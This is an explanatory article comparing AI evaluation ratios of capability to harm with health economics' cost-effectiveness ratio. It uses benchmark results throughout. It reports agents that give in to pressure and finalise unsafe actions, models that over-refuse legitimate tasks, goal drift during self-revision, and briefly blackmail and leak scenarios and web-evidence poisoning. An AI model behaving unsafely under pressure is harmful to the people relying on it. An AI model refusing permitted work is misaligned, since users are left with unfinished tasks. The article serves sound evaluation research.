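# Ratio metrics for trading capability against harm in AI evaluation

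## Capability, harm and the ratio that health economists use

Ratio metrics in AI evaluation combine a system's usefulness and harmfulness into one fraction. A typical one divides the capability a model gains by the alignment it loses. Evaluators use these ratios to compare different models, or one model before and after safety training. Health economists have for decades used a fraction of the same form, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. They have argued at length about when it misleads.

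### The scores

A capability score measures how well a system does useful tasks, and higher is better. A common one for AI agents (language models that call software tools and act over several steps) is the share of tasks they complete. A harm score measures how often a system causes harm or how severe that harm is, and lower is better.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports capability and harm scores for the same episodes. Agents work through simulated office tasks while a scripted outsider, whose messages come from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, presses them to cut corners. In one scenario, the summary for a building permit lists every inspection as passed, but the underlying records show a fire-safety inspection still pending. An agent that finalises the permit anyway is counted as behaving unsafely. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, behaved unsafely in 92.9% of its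 episodes (its harm score) and fully or partly completed the task in 16.5% (its capability score).

An agent can earn a low harm score by finding a safe way to do the job, or by doing very little. Jia and colleagues count it as over-refusal when an agent refuses or stops even though some safe step would have moved the legitimate task forward. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 25.9% of its episodes and Llama 3.3 in only 1.8%. Haiku was also unsafe in just 3.6%, so its caution had some benefit, but it left users with unfinished tasks.

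The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses through safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

alignment tax = capability score before safety training − capability score after it

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on safety examples raised its score on StrongReject from 44.83 to 90.48. StrongReject tests resistance to harmful requests, and a higher score is safer. The same training lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.33 to 57.30, a tax of 7.03 points. Its score fell by only 1.50 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and did not fall on the science questions of GPQA, so the size of the tax depends a good deal on which capability is measured.

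The tax also depends on the training method. Sun and colleagues tried a variant that removes from each training update the part most likely to disturb general abilities. The StrongReject score still reached 87.37, and the IFEval score fell only to 63.03. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly treats the tax as a family of trade-offs that appear under particular training and evaluation protocols, and advises against assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

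### Do safety and helpfulness conflict?

Measuring safety gains against lost capability makes sense only if there is a trade-off between the two. The results of two 2026 studies point to opposite conclusions about whether it exists, because the studies compare different things.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) retrained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of Metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the helpfulness instructions so that the helpfulness score would not partly measure safety.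 In the attempts used as training data, the two scores were almost unrelated, with a linear fit on one explaining only 1% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.01).

The retraining used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model towards the better of two recorded attempts. Plaut trained some versions for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one and then the other, and some for the average of both. He held out half the tasks for testing and scored each version with a different evaluator from the one used for its training data. Across all versions, the changes in safety and helpfulness from the original model fell along a downward-sloping line with an R² of 0.77. Training for both at once gave another point on that line. Models trained for safety and then helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain (measured against helpfulness training alone), but they were less helpful than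 models trained only for helpfulness.

Better results than those on the line are possible. With Qwen 3 32B as evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.62 on safety and 2.49 on helpfulness, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four original models, scored 1.39 and 2.25. An agent can earn full marks on both scales through ordinary behaviour, by looking up the missing information and then acting. Plaut's versions did not learn to do this, and he leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or something deeper.

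Jia and colleagues compared twelve finished models from different developers. For this part of their work they used 2,688 episodes, 224 per model, and had a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, rate task completion without seeing the safety verdicts. Seven of the twelve models show the pattern:

| Model | Unsafe episodes | Full or partial completion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
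| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 45.1% | 33.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 55.8% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.9% | 42.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

Across all twelve models, those that completed more tasks tended to have lower unsafe rates. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rates was −0.853, where −1 would mean that every safer model also completed more. The scenarios may explain part of this, because an agent that gives in to pressure often ends up doing a different task from the one it was given. In one case, the agent was asked for cheap office headsets and recommended a premium brand. Completion is also a somewhat subjective measure, since pairs of human annotators agreed on task progress in only 75.6% of a sample.

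Both findings can be true. Plaut starts from a given model and changes only its final training. Jia and colleagues compare models that differ in everything, including size, data, developer and release date, and a generally better model can be better on both counts. Similarly, a well-run hospital may be both cheaper and safer than its neighbour, even though an extra nurse would still cost either hospital money. A developer deciding how hard to push safety training faces something like Plaut's comparison, while a customer choosing between finished products faces the one Jia and colleagues make.

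Further evidence on whether greater capability makes models safer is mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that more capable computer-use agents are generally safer, but its safety rate excludes runs in which the agent failed to execute the task. Such failures matter a lot in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight phone-use models. General capability correlated at 0.906 with whether a model produced any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with whether it chose the safe action once it had produced a relevant action. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark whose harm scale gives higher scores for safer behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on safety.

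All such correlations are unreliable when they are based on few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) initially found a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across eighteen. The paper also correlated general knowledge with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and found −0.44 across 21 models but −0.16 across 40. The correlation of −0.853 that Jia and colleagues found is stronger than any of these, but it is based on only twelve models.

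### The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio

Health economists have the same two-score problem with money and health. *Real-life cost-effectiveness of benralizumab in patients with severe asthma* notes that, because the units differ, nobody can accept or reject a treatment in absolute terms. A treatment can only be judged against a comparator, which may be an older drug, usual care or no treatment.

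The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life weighted by its quality. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that patients value at 0.8 of full health counts as 0.8. YHEC's *Incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER)* (2016), a glossary entry from a health-economics consultancy in York, notes that this common unit lets analysts compare ICERs widely. The ratio itself is

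ICER = (cost of treatment − cost of comparator) ÷ (effect of treatment − effect of comparator)

Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse (2002), in *Thinking outside the box*, work through a Canadian trial that compared implantable defibrillators with the drug amiodarone in people who had survived dangerous heart rhythms. Mean cost per patient was C$87,715 with the device and C$38,600 with the drug, a difference of C$49,115. Life expectancy was 4.58 years with the device and 4.35 with the drug, a difference of 0.23 years. Dividing the difference in cost by the difference in life expectancy gives C$213,543 per year of life gained.

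That figure is not adjusted for quality of life. If, for illustration, patients in both groups lived all their years at a quality of 0.8, the gain would be 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.184 QALYs, and the ICER would rise to about C$267,000 per QALY.

### The plane and its quadrants

Economists usually draw these differences on the cost-effectiveness plane, a graph that Briggs and colleagues credit to Black's 1990 work. The comparator is at the origin. The horizontal axis shows how much more health the new treatment brings, and the vertical axis shows how much more it costs. Each treatment is a point, and its ICER is the slope of the line from the origin to that point.

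Most new treatments fall in the upper right quadrant, where they bring more health at more cost. A treatment in the lower right brings more health for less money, so economists say it dominates the comparator. A treatment in the upper left costs more and does less good, so the comparator dominates it. Treatments in the lower left save money but give up some health. The choice depends on how much money a unit of health is worth only when the treatment is in the upper right or lower left.

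The AI version of this graph is the trade-off plane. Capability lost takes the place of cost, and harm avoided takes the place of health gained. Both differences run from the comparator to the option, and this convention holds from here on:

- harm avoided = harm score of the comparator − harm score of the option
- capability lost = capability score of the comparator − capability score of the option

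A negative value for "capability lost" means a gain in capability, and a negative value for "harm avoided" means extra harm. On tests where a higher score means a safer model, harm avoided is the rise in the score. Compared with its untrained version, Sun and colleagues' Qwen model gained 45.65 points on StrongReject (harm avoided) and lost 7.03 points on IFEval (capability lost), a ratio of 0.15 IFEval points lost per StrongReject point gained.

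The data of Jia and colleagues fill all four quadrants if Qwen3.6-Plus is the comparator (figures in percentage points):

| Option | Harm avoided | Capability lost | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 10.7 | 4.5 | Upper right: safer, less capable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9 | −16.1 | Lower right: safer, more capable |
| Llama 3.3 | −37.1 | 21.0 | Upper left: more harmful, less capable |
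| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.1 | −4.9 | Lower left: more harmful, more capable |

These positions depend as much on which model is used for comparison as on the model being assessed. Compared with GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves to the upper right, because its harm is 15.2 points lower and its completion is 8.9 points lower.

### The appeal of a single number

A reader who wants the best model from a table with two or three columns has to decide what to do when the columns favour different models. A ratio ranks the models by a single figure, which fits in an abstract or on a leaderboard. There is demand for such a figure, as Wang and colleagues begin by observing that a developer choosing a model for an agent may compare the candidates on one safety score.

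Acting on a ratio requires a judgment about how bad a harmful answer is and how much a followed instruction is worth. The ratio looks neutral because calculating it, here by dividing 7.03 by 45.65, doesn't require that judgment. Briggs and colleagues can reject the defibrillator at C$213,543 per life-year only because they assume, for the sake of the example, that society will pay at most C$100,000. Health economists write this limit as λ, and it doesn't come from the trial's cost or survival figures.

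## Ratios that AI evaluations report

The closest AI counterpart of the ICER would divide capability lost by harm avoided, but few AI papers report it. Published ratios more often divide a gain in quality by any change in behaviour, an unwanted side effect by an intended one, success at harmful tasks with AI by success without it, or money spent by the number of correct answers.

### Quality gained per unit of drift

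Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, study a language model that repeatedly revises its own work. Their concern is that a model may drift away from its original goals as it gets better at its tasks. They measure the trade with a Capability Alignment Ratio (CAR):

CAR at cycle c = (quality at cycle c − quality at the start) ÷ Goal Drift Index at cycle c

A high ratio is taken to mean that a model gained a lot of capability and lost little alignment. If drift is harm, such a model is in the lower left quadrant of the trade-off plane, where it is more capable and more harmful than its starting point.

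The Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four differences between the model's current answers and its original ones:

- Semantic drift (weight 0.38) is the difference in meaning, which software estimates by turning both answers into vectors and comparing their directions.
- Distributional drift (0.29) is the distance between the model's recent answers, taken as a group, and its original ones.
- Structural drift (0.21) covers length, number of lines, code blocks, lists and other features of layout.
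- Lexical drift (0.12) is the difference in how often each word appears.

Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights on a small calibration set in which people had labelled answers as drifted or not. They then ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks: 63 programming problems from HumanEval, 63 school maths problems from GSM8K and 63 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In each cycle the model gave an answer, and an assessment of that answer went into a new prompt asking for a better one. Each run lasted 20 cycles unless a stopping rule ended it sooner.

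The results below are means over the tasks of each type. The last row is recalculated as the mean gain divided by the mean drift.

| | Code | Truthfulness | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.689 |
| Quality at the end | 0.795 | 0.704 | 0.805 |
| Quality gain | 0.123 | 0.026 | 0.116 |
| Goal Drift Index | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Share of constraints kept | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
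| CAR as reported | 0.671 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| Mean gain ÷ mean drift | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The ratio's main weakness is its denominator, an index that goes up whenever an answer changes, whether the change is harmful, neutral or an improvement. An answer that doubles in length gets the maximum score for change in length, even if the extra lines fix a bug. Quality can't rise unless some answers change, so any gain in the numerator also adds some drift to the denominator. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model is already misaligned, the index measures distance from a misaligned baseline.

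The experimenters also counted how often answers violated explicit constraints for each type of task, such as valid syntax for code and no fabrication for truthfulness. These counts are closer to a measure of harm, but the CAR doesn't include them. There were no violations in code or maths and 170 in truthfulness, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. By this measure, code and maths improved with no loss of alignment, although their drift in the CAR is about as large as that of truthfulness. The CAR therefore measures how much better the answers became relative to how much they changed, which doesn't show whether the model became less safe.

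### Averaging before or after dividing

The reported ratios of improvement to drift are similar for truthfulness (0.60) and code (0.67), but recalculating them by dividing the means gives code a ratio about five times that of truthfulness.

One possible cause is the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose one task gains 0.10 in quality with a drift of 0.10, and another gains 0.10 with a drift of 0.50. Their ratios are 1.0 and 0.2, so the mean of the ratios is 0.6. The mean gain is 0.10 and the mean drift is 0.30, so the ratio of the means is 0.33. Tasks with little drift get very high ratios, which raise the mean of the ratios. Sahoo and colleagues don't say which of the two they report.

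However, the order of averaging can't account for a gap this large. If each task's ratio is its gain divided by its drift, then its gain is its ratio times its drift, and the mean gain can differ from the mean ratio times the mean drift by at most the product of the two standard deviations. For truthfulness, the mean ratio times the mean drift is 0.599 × 0.354 = 0.212, and the product of the standard deviations is 0.138 × 0.118 = 0.016. The mean gain would therefore have to be at least 0.196, but the paper reports 0.026. The mean gains for code and maths would have to be at least 0.198 and 0.206, but the paper reports 0.123 and 0.116.

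The published ratios may use gains or drift from different cycles than the published means, or the calculation may depart from the formula. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of tasks that converged, which it gives as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Its count of 173 tasks out of 189 supports the higher figure. The mean gains and mean drift are safer to use because they show directly that truthfulness answers changed about as much as code answers but improved far less.

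The choice of average can change a headline result even when the arithmetic is correct. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks with or without AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI when proportional changes were averaged with a geometric mean, and 24% longer when mean times were compared. The two kinds of average can also give opposite results. In Lijo's constructed example, where a tool slows short tasks and speeds up long ones, the mean of ratios gives a 21% slowdown and the ratio of means gives a 10% saving.

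Lijo recommends the ratio of means, because a manager wants to know what share of the total hours the tool saves. The ICER also uses means. Briggs and colleagues had to use means in the defibrillator trial, because no patient received both treatments, so no patient had a ratio to average. Lijo makes the same point about experiments in which each task is done only once, with the tool or without it. Sahoo and colleagues could have used either method, because their model's starting answer and final answer belong to the same task.

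### Usefulness traded against errors

Some ratios come closer to the ICER's form. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how attaching a blank image to a text request affects refusals, using 100 harmless requests that look risky and 100 harmful ones from the same benchmark. The image made three of four commercial models refuse more often.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
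|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% | 3.8 |

If refusing a harmless request counts as capability lost, the last column is capability lost per unit of harm avoided. Zhang and colleagues give the range, 2.8 to 6.8, but decline to reduce their results to a single exchange rate. One reason is that there were so few harmful answers to prevent that the ratio is imprecise. Another is that the ratio assumes equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, while real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. If one request in a hundred were harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would refuse about 280 extra harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented, which is 99 times its benchmark ratio of 2.8.

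A similar mistake is easy to make with two error rates from a single model. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given don't support an answer. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered and failed to refuse 4.3% of those it should have refused. The paper divides the first rate by the second and concludes that the model refuses "14.6 times more often than necessary". But the two rates are percentages of different sets of questions. With 100 questions of each kind, GPT-4o would refuse 62.8 answerable ones and 95.7 unanswerable ones, for a total of 158.5 refusals, or about 1.6 times the 100 needed. The 14.6 shows only which kind of error has the higher rate, not how often the model errs. A model that is wrong 10% of the time on both kinds of question has the same ratio, 1, as a model that is wrong 50% of the time on both.

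Lijo avoids this by counting both sides over the same tasks. His break-even defect cost is the working time an AI tool saves divided by the extra errors that reach the client, which he presents as an ICER with minutes in place of money. In one experiment, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes over a problem, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes and added 0.245 wrong answers per consultant, or about 47 minutes saved per extra wrong answer. It was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer would take less than 47 minutes to correct later. Minutes and wrong answers mean the same thing outside the experiment, so a reader who knows how long a mistake takes to fix can apply this result much more easily than a drift index.

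### Side effects per unit of intended change

Several papers leave capability out and compare an intervention's unwanted effects with its intended one. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, changed how strongly four language models endorse a chosen value, such as security or hedonism, and measured what happened to their other values. Their gain-normalised deviation is

shift in another value ÷ size of the gain on the chosen value

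Dividing the change in other values by the gain on the target puts weak and strong interventions on a common scale. The ratio is a reasonable measure of precision but a poor measure of total damage. Suppose one intervention gains 0.80 on its target and moves another value by 0.10, while a second gains 0.02 and moves the other value by 0.01. The first has a ratio of 0.125 and the second 0.5, although the first moved the other value ten times as much. Chen and Shen also point out that the ratio can't show whether the other values move separately or together, so they use a different measure for that, based on correlations between the shifts.

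Researchers use similar fractions for steering, which alters a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activations while it runs. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) divides collateral change by the size of the steering effect. In one test, this ratio averaged 0.209 for interventions that a predictor had labelled clean and 0.281 for those it had labelled messy. Despite their lower ratio, the clean interventions weren't significantly more stable. For models that adopt a personality, *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) divides the side effects by the change achieved in the chosen trait, and omits the ratio where the trait barely changed.

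*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) defines both quantities for steering. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that a method closes on its target. Entanglement is the typical size (root mean square) of the score changes on all other tests. A ratio of the two would mix a share with raw points. It would also hide scale, because a method that closes 7% of the gap and moves the other scores by 1 point would tie with one that closes 70% and moves them by 10.

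Like the Goal Drift Index, entanglement counts an improvement as much as a deterioration, because it squares the changes. Chen and Shen argue that all unplanned change should count against an intervention because it shows a loss of precision and control, whatever its direction. That is fair for judging whether developers can predict what an intervention will do, but a buyer asking whether the model has become more harmful needs a measure that gives improvements and deteriorations different signs.

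### Harm with AI over harm without it

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests should measure what people can do with a model, rather than what the model writes by itself. Their harmful capability uplift ratio is

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone

People with AI and people without it attempt the same task, which stands in for a harmful one. The group without AI may still use web search and other ordinary tools. Testing the AI on its own as well shows whether the people contributed anything.

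Vaccaro and colleagues give three reasons for using a ratio. It is easy to read, since 1 means no uplift and 5 means performance rose fivefold. It has no units, so they consider it comparable across tasks with different scoring systems. It also covers the case where people achieve nothing without the model. U is then infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible.

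Earlier studies support different values for the ratio of people's scores with an AI model to their scores without one. In Anthropic's trials, people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. The ratio was 1.15 in a study of 100 participants doing research tasks for creating biological threats, and 0.94 in a study of 15 teams planning attacks. Neither of the latter two differences was statistically significant.

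The problem with the ratio is that it discards the starting level. U is 5 whether AI raises the success rate from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, but among a thousand people attempting the task, the first change adds 40 successes and the second adds 600. A change from 50% to 100% has a U of only 2, yet it adds 500 successes, far more than the change from 1% to 5%. The baseline also limits U, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If at least half of people succeed without AI, U cannot exceed 2.

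Comparing U across scoring systems is less safe than Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, at least for the subjective quality scores they include. A ratio has a fixed meaning only when zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 gives a U of 2, but if the experimenters had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the same improvement would be from 1 to 3, giving a U of 3.

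Most of these problems go away if the raw scores are available, and Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish them alongside the ratio, with confidence intervals. Even then, U describes only the harmful side of a model, so it can't show how much useful work a developer would give up by restricting the model.

### Money and computation

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the price of one attempt at a problem by the probability that the attempt succeeds. A model that charges 10 cents per attempt and is right 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, so a correct answer costs 50 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues compare the result with the fee of a human expert. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the expected cost per problem was $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, with an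 expert available as the alternative in both cases. (These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices are of historical interest only.)

This ratio has a clear meaning because both quantities have a true zero and the result is an amount of money someone would pay. It contains no harm score and counts only the price of another attempt when an answer is wrong, so it suits problems where users can recognise a correct answer and mistakes do no damage.

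*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measures the change in a model's values per unit of computation. The numerator is the distance the values moved, regardless of direction. The paper uses this ratio to compare the efficiency of methods such as prompting and retraining, but its choice between them is based on effectiveness.

### How common these ratios are

AI evaluations report ratios of capability to harm less often than separate scores. According to *Trust No Tool* (2026), most safety evaluations report how often attacks or unsafe actions succeed, while agent benchmarks often report usefulness separately. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) lists metrics including attack success, refusals, data leaks and tasks completed without breaking a policy, none of which divides capability by harm. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025)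 has a category for trade-offs between safety and utility, but describes it as checking whether a model stays helpful while respecting safety constraints, which doesn't require a ratio. These sources describe common practice, and a systematic count of papers could find more ratios.

Researchers who want to show the trade-off itself often draw a graph. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, plots each model's harmful compliance against its refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). The graph shows two facts that a ratio would hide. Solar Open, a Korean model, complies with few harmful requests but has the highest over-refusal rate of any model, at about 19%. No model has both harmful compliance under 15% and over-refusal under 2%.

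*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) recommends treating robustness, usefulness and computing cost as separate criteria, because the best choice of model depends on what the user needs. It tests ten models that search the web, where some pages contain planted false evidence. A defensive prompt made all ten more robust but less useful. With the defence in place, Kimi-K3 was the most robust and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept the most usefulness.

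Some papers combine capability and harm into a single number without dividing one by the other. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of an agent's score on harmless tasks and one minus its harm score, an average that is low if either part is low. *Trust No Tool* subtracts penalties for accepting malicious actions and for rejecting normal ones, because a system that rejects everything would otherwise look safe.

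## Negative ratios and dominance

An option dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. An option dominates its comparator on the trade-off plane when harm avoided is zero or more, capability lost is zero or less, and they aren't both zero. Choosing between the two doesn't require deciding how much capability a unit of harm is worth, because the dominant option is no worse on either score.

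Dominance is easy to spot in a table of the two scores. Among the seven models in Jia and colleagues' tests of agents under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower unsafe rate and a higher completion rate than every model except GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 completes more tasks but is unsafe more often, so neither model dominates the other. Someone who cares only about these two scores can rule out the other five models.

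A model that dominates another on two scores may not do so when a third is added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-refuses in 17.0% of its episodes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 6.7%, so neither dominates the other once over-refusal is included. *Economic evaluation* (Abbott, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about medicine, where a treatment that costs less and works better may still be a poor choice if it worsens an existing inequity.

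### Opposite results with the same ratio

Dividing capability lost by harm avoided discards the information that shows dominance. In the four cases below, all changes are in points relative to the comparator:

| Option | Capability lost | Harm avoided | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 10, avoids 5 | −10 | 5 | −2 | Dominates the comparator |
| Loses 10, adds 5 | 10 | −5 | −2 | Comparator dominates it |
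| Loses 10, avoids 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | Trade-off |
| Gains 10, adds 5 | −10 | −5 | 2 | Trade-off |

A ratio of −2 can belong to an option that is better on both capability and harm or to one that is worse on both. Inverting the fraction doesn't help, because its sign stays the same. A ratio of 0 is also ambiguous, since an option that avoids 10 points of harm with no loss of capability has the same ratio as one that adds 10 points of harm with no gain in capability.

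Abbott and colleagues call the negative ICER a trap because readers naturally take it to mean that a treatment saves money and improves health. It can also mean that a treatment costs more and worsens health, and the two cases can produce nearly the same ratio. *Considering the societal perspective in economic evaluations*, a systematic review of studies on depression, lists a 2009 evaluation by Stant and colleagues in which the treatment cost 653 currency units more per patient and lost 0.21 QALYs, for a ratio of −3,110. It also lists a 2014 evaluation by Vataire and colleagues in which the treatment cost 243 units less and gained 0.078 QALYs, for a ratio of −3,115. Readers can tell which treatment to avoid only because the review also reports the costs and QALYs.

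### Ranking by a negative ratio

Even when every option dominates the comparator, the size of the ratio doesn't show which is best. Take three such options:

- X gains 10 points of capability and avoids 5 of harm, for a ratio of −2.
- Y gains 10 and avoids 10, for a ratio of −1.
- Z gains 5 and avoids 5, for a ratio of −1.

Y is better than X because it gains as much capability and avoids more harm. X is better than Z because it avoids as much harm and gains more capability. Y is twice as good as Z on both scores, but the two have the same ratio, so neither "lower is better" nor "higher is better" gives the right order.

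When an option loses capability and avoids harm, the ratio rises if the option loses more capability or avoids less harm, both of which are worse. When an option gains capability and avoids harm, the ratio is negative, and the two improvements move it in opposite directions. A larger gain in capability makes it more negative, while a larger reduction in harm brings it closer to zero. Briggs and colleagues give a medical example with three treatments that all save money and extend life. The best treatment saves $2,000 and adds two years, so its ratio is −$1,000 per year. This falls between the ratios of the two treatments it dominates, which are −$2,000 and −$500 per year.

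Benchmark data produce stranger rankings, because they mix all four quadrants. With Qwen3.6-Plus as the comparator, the other six models in Jia and colleagues' results line up as follows, from the lowest ratio to the highest:

| Model | Capability lost | Harm avoided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | −25.0 | 39.7 | −0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 | 21.0 | −37.1 | −0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −16.1 | 54.9 | −0.29 |
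| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14.7 | 52.2 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 4.5 | 10.7 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4.9 | −3.1 | 1.58 |

Llama 3.3 is the most harmful and least capable model here, yet it ranks second, ahead of both Claude models, if lower ratios are better. If higher ratios are better, GLM-5.1 ranks last, even though it dominates three of the models above it.

### Positive ratios with opposite meanings

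A positive ratio means there is a trade-off, but it doesn't show the direction. Losing 10 points of capability to avoid 5 points of harm gives a ratio of 2, and so does gaining 10 points of capability by adding 5 points of harm. If λ, the most capability worth giving up to avoid one point of harm, is 3, then 5 points of harm are equivalent to 15 points of capability. The first change is therefore worth making and the second isn't. If λ is 1, the same harm is equivalent to only 5 points of capability, so the second change is worth making and the first isn't.

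This follows from the algebra. An option is worth taking if

capability lost < λ × harm avoided

Dividing both sides by harm avoided gives the familiar rule that the ratio must be below λ, provided harm avoided is positive. If it is negative, the inequality reverses and the ratio must be *above* λ. *hesim* (2021), which describes software for health-economic modelling, therefore applies the familiar rule to a treatment that is more effective and more costly, and treats the three other cases separately.

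The two options with a ratio of 2 can even be the same pair of models compared in opposite directions. If model B loses 10 points of capability and avoids 5 of harm compared with model A, then A gains 10 and adds 5 compared with B. Swapping the comparator changes the sign of both differences, so the ratio stays the same. At λ = 3, B is the right choice in either case, but a reader who accepts any switch with a ratio below 3 would move from A to B and then back to A.

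### The exchange in JAMA

Health economists debated negative ratios in the letters pages of *JAMA* in 1997. A US panel on cost-effectiveness had recommended that summary tables omit the ratios of dominated options. In *Reporting Cost-effectiveness Analyses With Confidence*, published that February, Sacristán and Obenchain (1997) agreed with this for point estimates of costs and effects. But to show uncertainty, they wanted confidence intervals for the ratios of all options, including those that looked dominated.

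Panel members Siegel, Weinstein and colleagues (1997) replied in the same issue with *Reporting Cost-effectiveness Analyses With Confidence-Reply*. They conceded that a finding of dominance may be premature when the underlying figures are uncertain, but kept the recommendation because extra ratios in the table make it harder to follow the calculation for the remaining options.

Dominance in AI benchmarks often depends on a handful of episodes. In Jia and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dominates Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran 224 episodes, and the published percentages imply that Sonnet had 2 unsafe episodes and 120 completions, while Haiku had 8 and 117. A rerun could easily reverse the difference of three completions.

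Stinnett and Mullahy answered the proposal for confidence intervals in a letter that appeared that June. They showed the problems that arise when the standard calculation gives a negative ratio, and argued that an interval around the ratio doesn't solve them. They proposed net benefit, which puts a value on the health gained and subtracts the cost, without dividing one by the other. Fryback, Siegel and colleagues (1997), in *The Negative Side of Cost-effectiveness Analysis-Reply*, accepted that a ratio is inappropriate when one option dominates the other. They added that the problem arises even when the best estimates don't show dominance, if the plausible range for the difference in either cost or health includes it.

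So by the summer of 1997 both the panel and its critics had doubts about negative ratios, and they differed mainly over what to report instead. Obenchain later approached the question more formally. Obenchain (2023), in *Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Statistical Inference*, sets out four conditions for a coherent measure of preference on the cost-effectiveness plane, and a ratio breaks at least two of them. One is monotonicity: more health at no extra cost, or less cost with no loss of health, must never lower an option's score. The other concerns relabelling. If P(x, y) is the preference for a treatment that adds health x at extra cost y, then

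P(x, y) = −P(−x, −y)

Swapping the treatment and the comparator must therefore reverse the sign of the preference, but it leaves a ratio unchanged. Net benefit meets all four conditions.

### Words in place of numbers

Health economists now usually write "dominant" or "dominated" instead of a negative ratio. *Inter-Regional Center for Automated Insulin in Diabetes (CIRDIA) and Hospital-Based Approaches*, a study of automated insulin delivery, follows this convention and cites a professional society's recommendations. It also treats a strategy as dominated if it costs more and works equally well, which matches the definition above. *An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (2020) has a separate status column in its results table, which marks one of the four example strategies as dominated. Standard care is the starting point, and the other two strategies have ICERs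 of $66,960 and $129,354 per QALY.

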